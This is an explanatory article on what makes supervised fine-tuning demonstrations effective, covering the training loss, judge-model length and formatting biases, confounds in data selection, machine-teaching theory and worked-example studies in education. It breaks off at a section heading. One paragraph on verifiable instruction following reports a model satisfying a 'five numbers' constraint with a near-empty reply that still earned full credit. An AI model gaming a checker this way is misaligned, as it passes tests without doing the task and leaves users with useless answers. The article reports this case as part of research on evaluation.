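# Which properties of demonstration examples matter most when teaching a model helpful behaviour

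## What a demonstration is and which of its properties can vary

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same sort, because both patterns occur in its training text.

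Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations. A demonstration is a training example that consists of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. This training is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning when the demonstrations show how to follow many kinds of request. Developers can have far more demonstrations available than they use. In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) gathered 707,000 from eight datasets and chose 100,000 to train on. Choosing among them requires some idea of what makes one demonstration better than another.

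### One request, two good responses

Suppose a user writes that the leaves on their basil plant are turning yellow and asks what to do. One acceptable response is the single line "Water it less, and check that the pot drains." Another is a page long. It gives overwatering as the most likely cause, because roots standing in water run short of oxygen, followed by a bulleted list of things to check and what to try if the leaves are still yellow in two weeks.

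Two answers to the same gardening question can both satisfy a gardener and still differ as training examples in length, in style (plain prose or a formatted list, brisk or chatty) and in whether they give reasons for the advice. They may also differ in who wrote them. A response is on-model if the model being trained wrote it, and off-model if a person or a different model did. Requests also vary in how difficult they are for a given learner, which researchers measure by error rate, perplexity or solution length.

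Other properties belong to the whole set. Ten thousand questions about houseplants have little diversity, however good each answer is. A related property, coverage, is how well a chosen subset represents the pool it came from. Style consistency is how alike the responses are in form, tone, layout and length. A developer can also arrange the examples in a particular order or leave the order to chance.

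### What training does with the pair

SFT works on one token at a time. The training software splits the prompt and the response into tokens and runs both through the model. At each position in the response it reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the demonstration. It takes the logarithm of each probability, adds the logarithms up and flips the sign. With x for the prompt, y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the response and θ for the model's adjustable numbers, or weights, the loss is

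L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

An optimiser then shifts the weights slightly to lower this number and moves on to the next batch of examples. One pass through the whole set is an epoch. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) gives the same objective for today's reasoning models, whose demonstrations include the reasoning as well as the answer.

The formula has no term for helpfulness, so a bullet mark counts as much as the word "drains". The page-long basil response contributes many times more terms than the one-liner. Whether it also has many times more influence on the weights depends on whether the software sums the token losses or averages them within each example. Because next-token probabilities sum to one, training on the response that opens with "Water" makes every other opening less likely, including the other response's, even when those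 openings are good.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. If a model gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the losses are 0.693 and 2.079 using natural logarithms. Their average is 1.386, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity doesn't measure the quality of a text, and the same response will have a different perplexity under a different model.

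### How researchers measure helpfulness

"Helpful" in this literature means roughly that a model does what the user asked, completely and in the form requested. Researchers measure this in several ways, which do not always agree.

The most common measure is a win rate from a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer each one, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. This method works for open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as the basil question, but the result depends on the judge. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same responses. Swapping one judge for another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points,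 though the ranking of models hardly changed.

Other tests set constraints that a short program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. IFEval, from 2023, has 25 types of constraint, and leading models now score close to the maximum. Models score much lower on harder versions. In ComplexIF, the constraints arrive at different turns of a conversation and must all hold in the final response, and the best of 14 models met them all on 48.4% of the tasks.

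A program gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only the properties it was written to check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request with an added constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. Judge models rated that reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint.

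The choice of test can decide which training set looks best. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on many subsets of training data and scored each resulting model on AlpacaEval and IFEval. The two sets of scores correlated weakly for small subsets and almost negatively for the largest.

A developer also wants the lesson to carry over to out-of-distribution requests, which differ from the training examples in topic, format or situation. Testing this requires kinds of request that were left out of training. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which uses types of constraint that its training set leaves out, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. A gain can also be limited to the skill that training targeted. When Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations by reinforcement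 learning with a reward for satisfying checkable constraints, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9. On three broader tests of instruction following, the trained models beat their starting points in only 14 of 45 comparisons. That study used reinforcement learning rather than SFT, but a study of demonstrations that reports a single familiar benchmark also leaves open whether its gains extend beyond that benchmark.

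### Judge models and long answers

Judge models have tended to favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the instruction telling a GPT-4 model how much detail to give. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose.

Their remedy is a regression. They model the judge's verdict as

P(win) = logistic(model term + φ · tanh(standardised length difference) + instruction term)

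The model term represents the tested model's general quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term represents how hard each request is. The coefficient φ captures how strongly the verdicts follow length, and the tanh function flattens out, so beyond a certain point extra words have almost no further effect. Setting the length difference to zero in the fitted regression and recomputing the win rate gives an estimate of what the judge would have said if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the same pair of prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

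More recent measurements are hard to reduce to one trend. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other to about 2.8 times its length, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3-70B came out at +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.40, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer at −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it covers, with a warning against generalising from a single rubric. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded answers with empty words. GPT-3.5 Turbo had tended to reward the padding, while five judges from 2026 marked it down, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. (Their prompt told every judge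 to ignore length.)

However, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. When the researchers made every summary a fixed share of its article's length, the longer summary won 57%.

These findings can plausibly be reconciled by distinguishing padding from length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. A longer summary usually contains more of the article, whereas padding adds words without adding information. Newer judges seem to have stopped rewarding padding, but it is much less clear that they have stopped rewarding extra information that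 a reader doesn't want. Formatting may now be the larger worry. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured text in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) over plain prose with identical content, while two human annotators showed nothing like the same preference on a small subsample.

Length control therefore remains standard, but it has drawbacks. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average than one trained on preferences set by a rule based on model size. The GPT-4o-trained model did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, probably because of the length correction. If some of the extra text was useful to readers, the correction penalised real quality. The correction also adjusts the total score and leaves individual verdicts unchanged, as Ayyagari (2026) notes in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. When Ayyagari reran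 identical comparisons on two standard benchmarks, about 5% of one leading judge's verdicts flipped, so score differences of a point or two between training sets deserve little trust.

### Why one property is hard to isolate

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether long responses make better demonstrations. They train one model on the longest responses in a large pool and another on the shortest, and the first model performs better. But the long responses answer different requests from the short ones. A question about the capital of Peru needs only one word, so the long set leaves it out and contains more proofs, programs and essays. The long set also has harder requests, different topics and a different layout, and its responses probably include reasoning more often. Any of these differences could have produced the better result.

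The methods researchers use to select examples also mix these properties together. Deita, a popular method, ranks demonstrations by complexity and quality scores, but Mirza and colleagues found that its complexity score was strongly biased towards long sequences. When they ran Deita on a pool made up almost entirely of two of seven task types, it chose a subset more lopsided than the pool, although they had expected its preference for dissimilar examples to even out the mixture. According to *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, methods that select solutions to which a model assigns high probability or low perplexity consistently pick those with longer individual steps.

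An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient to see what it contributed, comes closer to isolating one property. The researcher keeps the prompts fixed and rewrites only the responses, but it is hard to change only one property of a response. Cutting the explanation about waterlogged roots from the long basil response removes reasoning but also makes the response shorter. Replacing the explanation with filler of equal length preserves the length but makes the response worse in a new way. Well-designed studies use several such controls and look for an effect that appears under all of them.

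### Random baselines and token budgets

Papers on data selection have often compared a model trained on a chosen subset with a model trained on the full dataset. If the subset model scores higher, that shows less data can suffice, but a random subset might have done as well. Testing whether the selection helped requires a random baseline, which is a model trained on the same number of examples picked at random. Repeating the random draw also shows how much scores vary by chance, and Diddee and Ippolito used three draws for this purpose. Across more than 60 experimental set-ups, they found no selection method that consistently beat random sampling. One method looked best on a particular dataset at 5,000 examples and came last at 10,000.

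For the comparison to be fair, only the choice of examples can differ. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) lists what must be the same for every method: the pool, number of examples, shuffling order, random seed, training schedule and number of epochs.

Sets with the same number of examples can contain different amounts of training text. *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) points out that one instruction dataset can mix exchanges of 50 tokens with conversations of more than 1,000. The gap is wider for long worked solutions. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on subsets of 10,000 mathematics solutions, using a different rule to choose each subset from the same pool.

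| Rule for choosing 10,000 solutions | Training tokens per epoch | Average score on eight maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| RSR (how the model ranks each token, and how surprising it is) | 34.9 million | 51.24 |
| Random | 60.3 million | 55.03 |
| TEMP (how the loss reacts to perturbation) | 64.9 million | 57.48 |
| Highest perplexity | 117.2 million | 57.93 |
| Longest | 142.3 million | 58.73 |

Among these five rules, the score rises with the number of tokens. The subset of longest solutions scored 3.7 points higher than the random subset, but it also contained 2.4 times as much text. A random subset with that many tokens would have held about 23,600 solutions instead of 10,000. The comparison between TEMP and random sampling is more informative because the two subsets have nearly the same number of tokens, and TEMP still scored 2.45 points higher.

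Fixing the token budget removes this advantage but creates a smaller problem. A budget of 60.3 million tokens fits only about 4,200 of the longest solutions at their average length, so the model trains on fewer than half as many distinct problems as it would under random sampling, and length is again confounded with diversity. A careful study of length would report results for both equal numbers of examples and equal numbers of tokens.

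## Theory: the best examples for a known learner

Comparing training sets by experiment is slow, and the properties of interest tend to vary together. A teacher who knew exactly how a learner turns examples into behaviour could calculate the best examples instead. Machine teaching is the study of that calculation. The teacher starts with the model they want and looks for the training set that will produce it with the least effort, whereas ordinary machine learning starts with a training set and fits a model to it.

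Someone who already knows the answer may still need training data to teach it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can sort rocks by type but can't copy that skill into a student's head, and so has to choose which rocks to show. A developer is in a similar position, because people can often recognise a helpful answer but can't write down the billions of weights that would make a model give one.

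Zhu and colleagues set out the problem as one optimisation inside another:

min over D of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η|D|

where θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖², summing over the examples (x, y) in D

D is the teaching set, |D| is the number of examples in it, θ* is the target weights, and θ̂ is the weights the learner ends up with. The lower line describes the learner, which picks weights that give a low loss ℓ on the examples, with a penalty λ on large weights. The upper line describes the teacher, who wants θ̂ close to θ*, with a penalty η for each example. The teacher can't solve the upper line on its own, because scoring a candidate set requires working out which weights the learner would get from it.

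Any other measure of the teacher's dissatisfaction, including error on a test set, can replace the distance between weights, and any other measure of teaching effort can replace the number of examples. Another version of the problem sets a limit on effort and minimizes the error within it. A developer choosing 10,000 demonstrations from a larger pool faces this version.

### Two examples instead of a hundred

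Suppose a rule labels each number from 0 to 1 "no" if it is below a threshold and "yes" otherwise. The true threshold is 0.37, and the learner has to get within 0.01 of it. The learner accepts any threshold that fits its examples.

With random examples, the learner can locate the threshold only to within the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". The average gap among n random numbers is about 1/n, so the learner needs on the order of 100 examples. A learner that chooses its own questions needs only seven. It asks about 0.5, learns which half contains the threshold, asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Six questions leave an interval of 1/64, or about 0.016, and the seventh reduces it to about 0.008.

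A teacher needs two examples, 0.365 labelled "no" and 0.375 labelled "yes", because every threshold that fits both is close enough. If the tolerance falls to 0.001, the random learner needs about 1,000 examples and the questioner about ten. The teacher still needs two, but places them closer together.

Neither example is much use alone. The pair works because the two are almost identical but have different labels. The nearest equivalent among demonstrations might be two questions about a basil plant with yellow leaves, identical except that one mentions soaking wet soil and the other dry soil, with responses that give opposite advice. The pair of numbers is also quite unrepresentative of those the learner will meet later, so a method that chose typical examples would miss it.

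But the best pair depends on how well the learner can tell similar items apart. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Zhu (2013) considers a learner that struggles to do this, and adds a penalty of c divided by the gap between the two examples. The teacher then minimises log(gap) + c/gap, which is lowest when the gap equals c. If c is 0.05, the best examples are 0.345 and 0.395, and moving them closer makes the lesson worse. In another of Zhu's cases, the penalty for using examples outweighs their benefit, so the best teaching set is empty.

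### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure of how hard a whole family of rules is to teach. They call a rule that labels every possible instance "yes" or "no" a concept, and a family of such rules a concept class, C. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in the class. The teaching dimension is

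TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over τ in T(c) of |τ|)

where T(c) is the set of all teaching sequences for c and |τ| is the length of a sequence. For each concept, take the shortest sequence that singles it out. The teaching dimension is the length of that sequence for the concept that needs the longest one. The sequence has to work for any learner whose rule fits the examples. This requirement stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in advance, such as showing the third instance to mean the third concept.

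The teaching dimension is known for rules that require several features at once. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives it as min(r + 2, n + 1), where n is the number of features and r is the number that matter. Suppose a short reply is right when a request is factual, simple and urgent, and 17 other features make no difference. The formula then gives five examples. Two are requests that have all three relevant features but differ in each of the other 17. Both get short replies, which shows that none of the 17 matters. Each of the other three requests lacks exactly one relevant feature and gets a long reply, which shows that the missing feature matters. The ideal set therefore varies all the irrelevant features together and the relevant ones one at a time. Varying both kinds at random would teach less per example.

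Some classes of rules look simple but are very hard to teach. Suppose there are 100 kinds of request, and a class contains one rule to answer them all and 100 rules that each refuse a different kind. Any rule with an exception can be taught with one example of the request it refuses. Teaching the rule with no exceptions takes 100 examples, one of each kind, because each example rules out only one other rule. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can be as large as the number of rules minus one, the highest value possible. Without the rule that has no exceptions, the teaching dimension of this class drops to one.

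Many of these examples are needed only because the learner must learn the rule exactly. A learner that wrongly believed in one exception would still handle 99 of the 100 kinds correctly. A developer who can tolerate rare lapses therefore needs far fewer examples than the teaching dimension implies, but if the model must never refuse a legitimate request, the examples may need to cover nearly every kind.

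A learner's own preferences can also reduce the number of examples it needs. Many lines can separate two labelled points in a plane, but a support vector machine, a standard classification method, always picks the boundary farthest from the nearest points on either side. Zhu and colleagues note that two points are enough to teach it a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, as long as the boundary cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. Pretrained language models also have strong preferences, which may help explain why small sets of demonstrations can change their behaviour a great deal, although a result about flat boundaries can't establish that.

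### When the choice of examples is itself evidence

So far the learner has used only the labels. It could also consider why it received these examples and not others. Suppose two equally likely rules remain: short answers are right only for houseplant questions, or for both houseplant and lawn questions. The learner then receives an example with a short answer to a houseplant question.

In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) distinguish several ways that example could have come about. Under weak sampling, someone picks a question at random from everything users ask and then labels it. The example fits both rules equally well, so the odds stay even. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random from the questions that the rule covers. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a houseplant question has a probability of 1 under the narrow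 rule and 1/2 under the broad one. Bayes' rule gives the narrow rule a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. That probability rises to 8/9 after three houseplant questions in a row and to 99.9% after ten, but a single lawn question would reduce it to zero.

Under strong sampling, the probability of n examples given a rule h that covers |h| cases is (1/|h|)ⁿ, if the rule covers them all. This favours narrower rules, a preference psychologists call the size principle. It implies that a learner shown several similar examples will infer a narrower rule, and that adding more examples without adding variety will narrow it further.

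People follow the size principle only some of the time. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments in which people extended a new word more broadly after one example than after three. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people obeyed it more often when he told them the sampling was strong, but still not consistently. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, found that more examples made people generalise less when they saw only one category, but that when they saw two, adding examples to one of them made people extend that category further. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, point out that established theories predict each result, through different mechanisms. The size principle predicts the narrowing, while models that add up a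 new item's similarity to every stored example predict the widening. Demonstration sets usually contain several kinds of response, so the two-category result may be the closer analogy.

A good teacher does something more deliberate than drawing at random from the cases a rule covers. In pedagogical sampling, as Shafto and colleagues define it, the teacher prefers data d that would lead the learner to the right rule h, and the learner interprets the data with that preference in mind:

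P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful data. At zero, the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the rule, and as α grows without limit, the teacher picks only the most helpful ones. The researchers set α to 1 throughout. The two equations depend on each other, and one way to solve them is to start from random sampling and update each in turn until neither changes.

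In the gardening case, under strong sampling, the learner gives the broad rule a probability of 1/3 after a houseplant question and 1 after a lawn question. A teacher with the broad rule in mind is therefore three times as likely to pick the lawn question, so the probability of a houseplant question is 1/4, compared with 1/2 in a random draw. A learner that expects this gives the narrow rule a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5, after a houseplant question. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the probability to 6/7, then 8/9, approaching 1. A single example ends up as persuasive as a long run of random ones, because a teacher who meant the broad rule would have chosen the lawn question.

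Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on 73 undergraduates with a game about rectangles. Eighteen acted as teachers, who saw a rectangle on a board and placed two points to help a learner guess it. The software marked each point as inside or outside the rectangle. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points in the corners, while students who picked the points themselves showed no significant tendency to do so. The teachers had found the two-dimensional version of the threshold solution without instruction. However, they had no actual partner, and the shapes were far simpler than what a language model learns.

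SFT does not include the learner's side of this reasoning. Its loss scores the response given the prompt, with no term for how likely anyone was to choose that prompt. As under weak sampling, two rules that give the same responses to the training prompts get the same loss, even if one is much broader than the other. A fine-tuned model may still generalise narrowly from a narrow set of examples, but the cause would have to be its pretraining or how the optimiser changes the weights.

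### Demonstrations for a learner that infers a goal

Labelled points are very different from demonstrations of skilled behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a closer case. The learner takes an expert's actions and infers a reward function, a formula for how desirable each situation is, under which those actions would be the best available. It can then pursue the same goal in situations the expert never demonstrated.

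The usual assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights w. If the expert takes action a in situation s, the learner can conclude that a leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative b:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the expert can expect after taking action a in situation s. Every inequality of this kind removes some of the possible weights. An informative demonstration is one that removes many.

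Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid of six cells, one of them grey. One optimal route avoids the grey cell but leaves open the possibility that grey and white cells have the same reward. Another, which starts in the top right corner, takes a detour around the grey cell and determines everything about the reward that affects behaviour. Both routes are optimal, but the detour is more informative because it shows that the expert cares more about avoiding the grey cell than about taking a shorter route. By analogy, a demonstration of helpfulness might teach more when it has to trade one aim against another, such as brevity against completeness, than when a single answer serves both.

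*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents an algorithm that selects the most informative demonstrations. It repeatedly adds the demonstration that most reduces the volume of reward weights still possible. In a user study, instructions based on this idea helped human teachers. Brown and Niekum found that the algorithm often stops too early. If the expert demonstrates two equally good actions in the same situation, the two resulting inequalities force the weights to satisfy an exact equality. The volume then drops to zero and the algorithm stops, even though many reward functions remain possible.

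Their replacement lists the inequalities that define the expert's behaviour, discards redundant ones, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities. On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, it needed about 17 single moves on average to teach the task. The learner then chose wrongly in fewer than 1% of cells, and the calculation took under a second. The volume method, at its most thorough setting, stopped after about eight moves, took nearly three hours and left the learner choosing wrongly in 19% of cells.

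Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes the demonstrator is teaching well. It gives more weight to reward functions under which the demonstrations would have been both optimal and informative. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned more efficiently than a standard learner from the same demonstrations. This assumption could mislead the learner if the demonstrator had chosen examples carelessly.

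### How far the theory reaches language models

The learner most like a fine-tuned language model appears in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, by Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021). It copies the teacher's actions directly, and its loss has the same form as the SFT loss. At each step, their teacher picks the demonstration with the highest ratio of

probability under the teacher ÷ probability under the learner

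Suppose the teacher gives three candidate demonstrations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and the learner gives them 0.4, 0.01 and 0.0005. The ratios of teacher to learner probability are 1.25, 30 and 2, so the teacher picks the second. The third is the least likely under the learner, but it is almost as unlikely under the teacher. On this account, high perplexity under the learner is useful only when the teacher is likely to give the same response, so selecting by perplexity alone can't distinguish a useful demonstration from an odd one.

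When applied to text, the rule would favour long responses unless it were corrected for length, because the ratio multiplies across tokens. If a teacher gives each token a probability only 1.1 times the learner's, the ratio is 2.6 for a response of ten tokens and almost 14,000 for one of a hundred. Yengera and colleagues tested the rule on simulated driving and navigation, where this bias matters less than it would for written answers. Developers would also need a source for the teacher's probabilities. A stronger model could supply them, but the learner would then be taught that model's habits, including the unhelpful ones.

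A larger obstacle is that nobody knows a language model as well as these theories require. The full theory assumes the teacher knows the loss, the starting weights, every training setting and the target. Developers know the first three for their own models, but they can't predict the result of training without running it, and they have no target weights. Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, point out that distance between weights is a poor guide for learners with very many weights, such as large neural networks. They propose choosing a small set whose distribution resembles that of the full data, which amounts to seeking coverage. A developer could instead use a benchmark score to measure the teacher's dissatisfaction, as Zhu and colleagues allow, but the best set would then reflect any flaw in the benchmark, including a judge's preference for long answers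 or markdown.

Finding the best set of examples is also intractable. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 demonstrations from 100, and scoring one choice properly requires training a model on it. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple teaching problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that for one class of compact logical formulas, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially. Practical methods therefore rely on shortcuts, such as using gradients to estimate an example's effect without a full training run.

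Finally, the best set for one learner can mislead another. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a line y = θx by ridge regression, a method that shrinks its estimate towards zero. From a single example (x, y), it infers θ = xy/(x² + λ). The teacher's target is θ = 1 and it assumes λ = 1, so the best example at x = 1 is y = 2, which gives 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If λ is 2, the learner infers 2/3 instead. If the learner doesn't shrink its estimate (λ = 0), it infers 2, although y = 1, the point on the target line, would have taught it θ = 1.

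The ideal example in this case is false because the teacher exaggerates the true value at x = 1, which is 1, to compensate for a learner that under-reacts. A set like this for a language model might contain responses that no user would want, and would harm a model that copied them faithfully. If the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set can teach the ridge learner exactly, though the teacher can test the learner along the way and adjust.

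A teacher who is unsure of the learner can aim for the best average result across plausible learners, or for the best result for whichever learner does worst. Shafto and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping α finite. A teacher who uses only the best example depends entirely on being right about the learner, while one who spreads the choice over several good examples loses less if wrong. This may be part of why random subsets were so hard to beat in Diddee and Ippolito's comparisons. Developers run the same risk whenever they select a dataset using one model and train a different model on it.

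## Experiments on people: what makes one worked example useful

Nobody has an exact model of how people learn either, so educational psychologists compare teaching materials by experiment. They usually assign students at random to different materials and test them, often on problems that differ from those they practised. Success on such problems is called transfer. Much of this research is about worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions. A demonstration has the same form, with a request in place of the problem and a response in place of the solution.

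### Studying a solution instead of searching for one

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) questioned the usual practice of giving students many problems to solve. In the first of their five experiments, more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at distinguishing similar-looking equations that need different solutions. Sweller and Cooper argued that skill in algebra depends on having many schemas, each a memory of a type of problem and how to solve it.

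The other four experiments tested worked examples as a way to build schemas. Students got through worked examples much faster than conventional problems, and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, they took about half as long on the test as students who had practised solving problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper. Psychologists call this advantage the worked-example effect.

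The standard explanation comes from Sweller's cognitive load theory. Suppose a beginner has to solve (x + 3)/4 = y for x. They could start by multiplying by 4, subtracting 3 or splitting the fraction, and they have to keep the equation, the goal and the possible moves in mind while they decide. Working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using, is limited, so searching for a solution leaves less of it for learning that the same two steps solve all equations of this form. A beginner can therefore get the right answer and learn little from it. A worked example shows the steps, 4y = x + 3 and then x = 4y − 3, so the beginner can think about why each one follows.

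In Sweller and Cooper's experiments, worked examples helped only on problems with the same structure as the ones studied. Later experiments found benefits for transfer too, as van Harsel, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2019) note in *Effects of different sequences of examples and problems on motivation and learning*. Many studies alternate examples with practice problems, but van Harsel and colleagues also compared students who were given only four examples of approximating the area under a curve with students who were given only four problems. The examples-only group scored higher, both among 124 engineering students and among 81 trainee teachers. This condition is the closest to SFT, which supplies a complete response every time.

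### The average effect and what changes it

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effect sizes. The average effect was g = 0.48, where g is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught with worked examples would outscore about 68% of the comparison group.

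The researchers also compared effects across different kinds of studies. Examples had a medium-sized benefit both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it. Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that included incorrect ones. Effects were smaller when the materials prompted students to explain the examples to themselves.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the average. Random assignment within a study makes its two groups comparable, but nobody randomly assigned studies to use prompts or incorrect examples. For example, researchers may have chosen incorrect examples for topics that students often misunderstand, and those topics may be harder to teach by any method.

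Incorrect examples also work differently in SFT than in teaching people. A teacher can tell a student that a solution is wrong and ask where the mistake is, but a model trained with a wrong solution as the response would learn to make the same mistake. A developer could instead put the wrong solution in the prompt and write a response that finds the error.

### Layout and labels

Even a correct example can be hard to learn from if its parts are badly arranged. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviews a 1988 study by Tarmizi and Sweller in which students worked through six pairs of geometry problems. One group received a solution to the first problem in each pair. When the explanation was separate from the diagram, the examples gave no advantage, and students who had only practised solved the test problems faster. When the researchers wrote the explanation into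 the diagram, the examples became more effective than practice. Tarmizi and Sweller concluded that matching the text to the diagram had used up the mental capacity the examples were supposed to save.

Marking the stages of a solution can also help. In 1990 Catrambone and Holyoak used four examples to teach college students the Poisson distribution, a formula for the probability of a given number of events. Some students' examples included notes on the purpose of each stage. The notes made a difference on only one of six test problems, one that required students to adapt the method. But Atkinson and colleagues report that in Catrambone's later experiments, labelling the stages consistently helped on transfer problems. The wording of the labels mattered less than their presence, and putting each group of steps on its own line worked just as well. Catrambone proposed that grouping the steps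 leads learners to ask why those steps belong together.

### When detailed examples stop helping

Worked examples help beginners most. As learners advance, the benefit shrinks and can turn into a disadvantage, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) found that inexperienced mechanical trade apprentices performed better and reported less mental load after studying worked examples than after solving problems. Once the apprentices had more experience, solving problems worked better.

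Bichler, Schwaighofer and colleagues (2019), in *How Working Memory Capacity and Shifting Matter for Learning with Worked Examples*, give numbers for the decline. They had 115 university students spend 45 minutes on six descriptions of research projects, identifying the variables and choosing a research design and a statistical analysis for each. About half the students also saw step-by-step solutions. On a test with a maximum of 26 points, the average score rose from 4.01 to 8.41 with worked examples and from 4.75 to 8.16 without them. The advantage depended on how much students knew at the start:

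| Prior knowledge (score before training) | Extra points gained with worked examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1.58) | 1.99 | 0.67 |
| Average (4.29) | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| High (7.01) | −0.09 | 0.68 |

The advantage fell by 0.38 points for each extra point of prior knowledge, reaching zero at a score of about 6.8. The last figure in the table is much smaller than its standard error, so this experiment shows that the examples stopped helping but not that they did harm. Even the students with high prior knowledge had earned only about a quarter of the available points, so they were far from expert. Bichler and colleagues were replicating an earlier study that had not found this pattern, perhaps because its students differed too little in what they knew.

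Students who know more about statistics may also differ in other ways, such as motivation. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* avoided this problem by creating the difference in knowledge. The researchers randomly gave some of 93 students an introductory text with added examples and illustrations, which made them relative experts, and then gave some students in each group extra explanations. The expertise reversal effect appeared on the transfer test but not on the retention test.

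According to cognitive load theory, the reversal happens because advanced learners already have the relevant schema and waste effort reconciling it with an explanation they don't need. However, Bichler and colleagues found little support for the theory's account of why worked examples help. Students with worked examples reported about as much mental effort as students without them. The benefit also didn't depend on working-memory capacity, even among another 116 students, who all worked against a visible countdown.

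The theory could still be right if complex material overloads everyone, since individual differences in capacity would then hardly matter. The study's memory tests were also not very reliable. But the benefit of worked examples did vary with students' ability to switch between tasks, from 2.13 points for weak switchers to −0.04 for strong ones. Bichler and colleagues suggest that worked examples may help mainly by making the concepts clearer. The evidence that worked examples help beginners is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they help.

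### Cover stories and underlying structure

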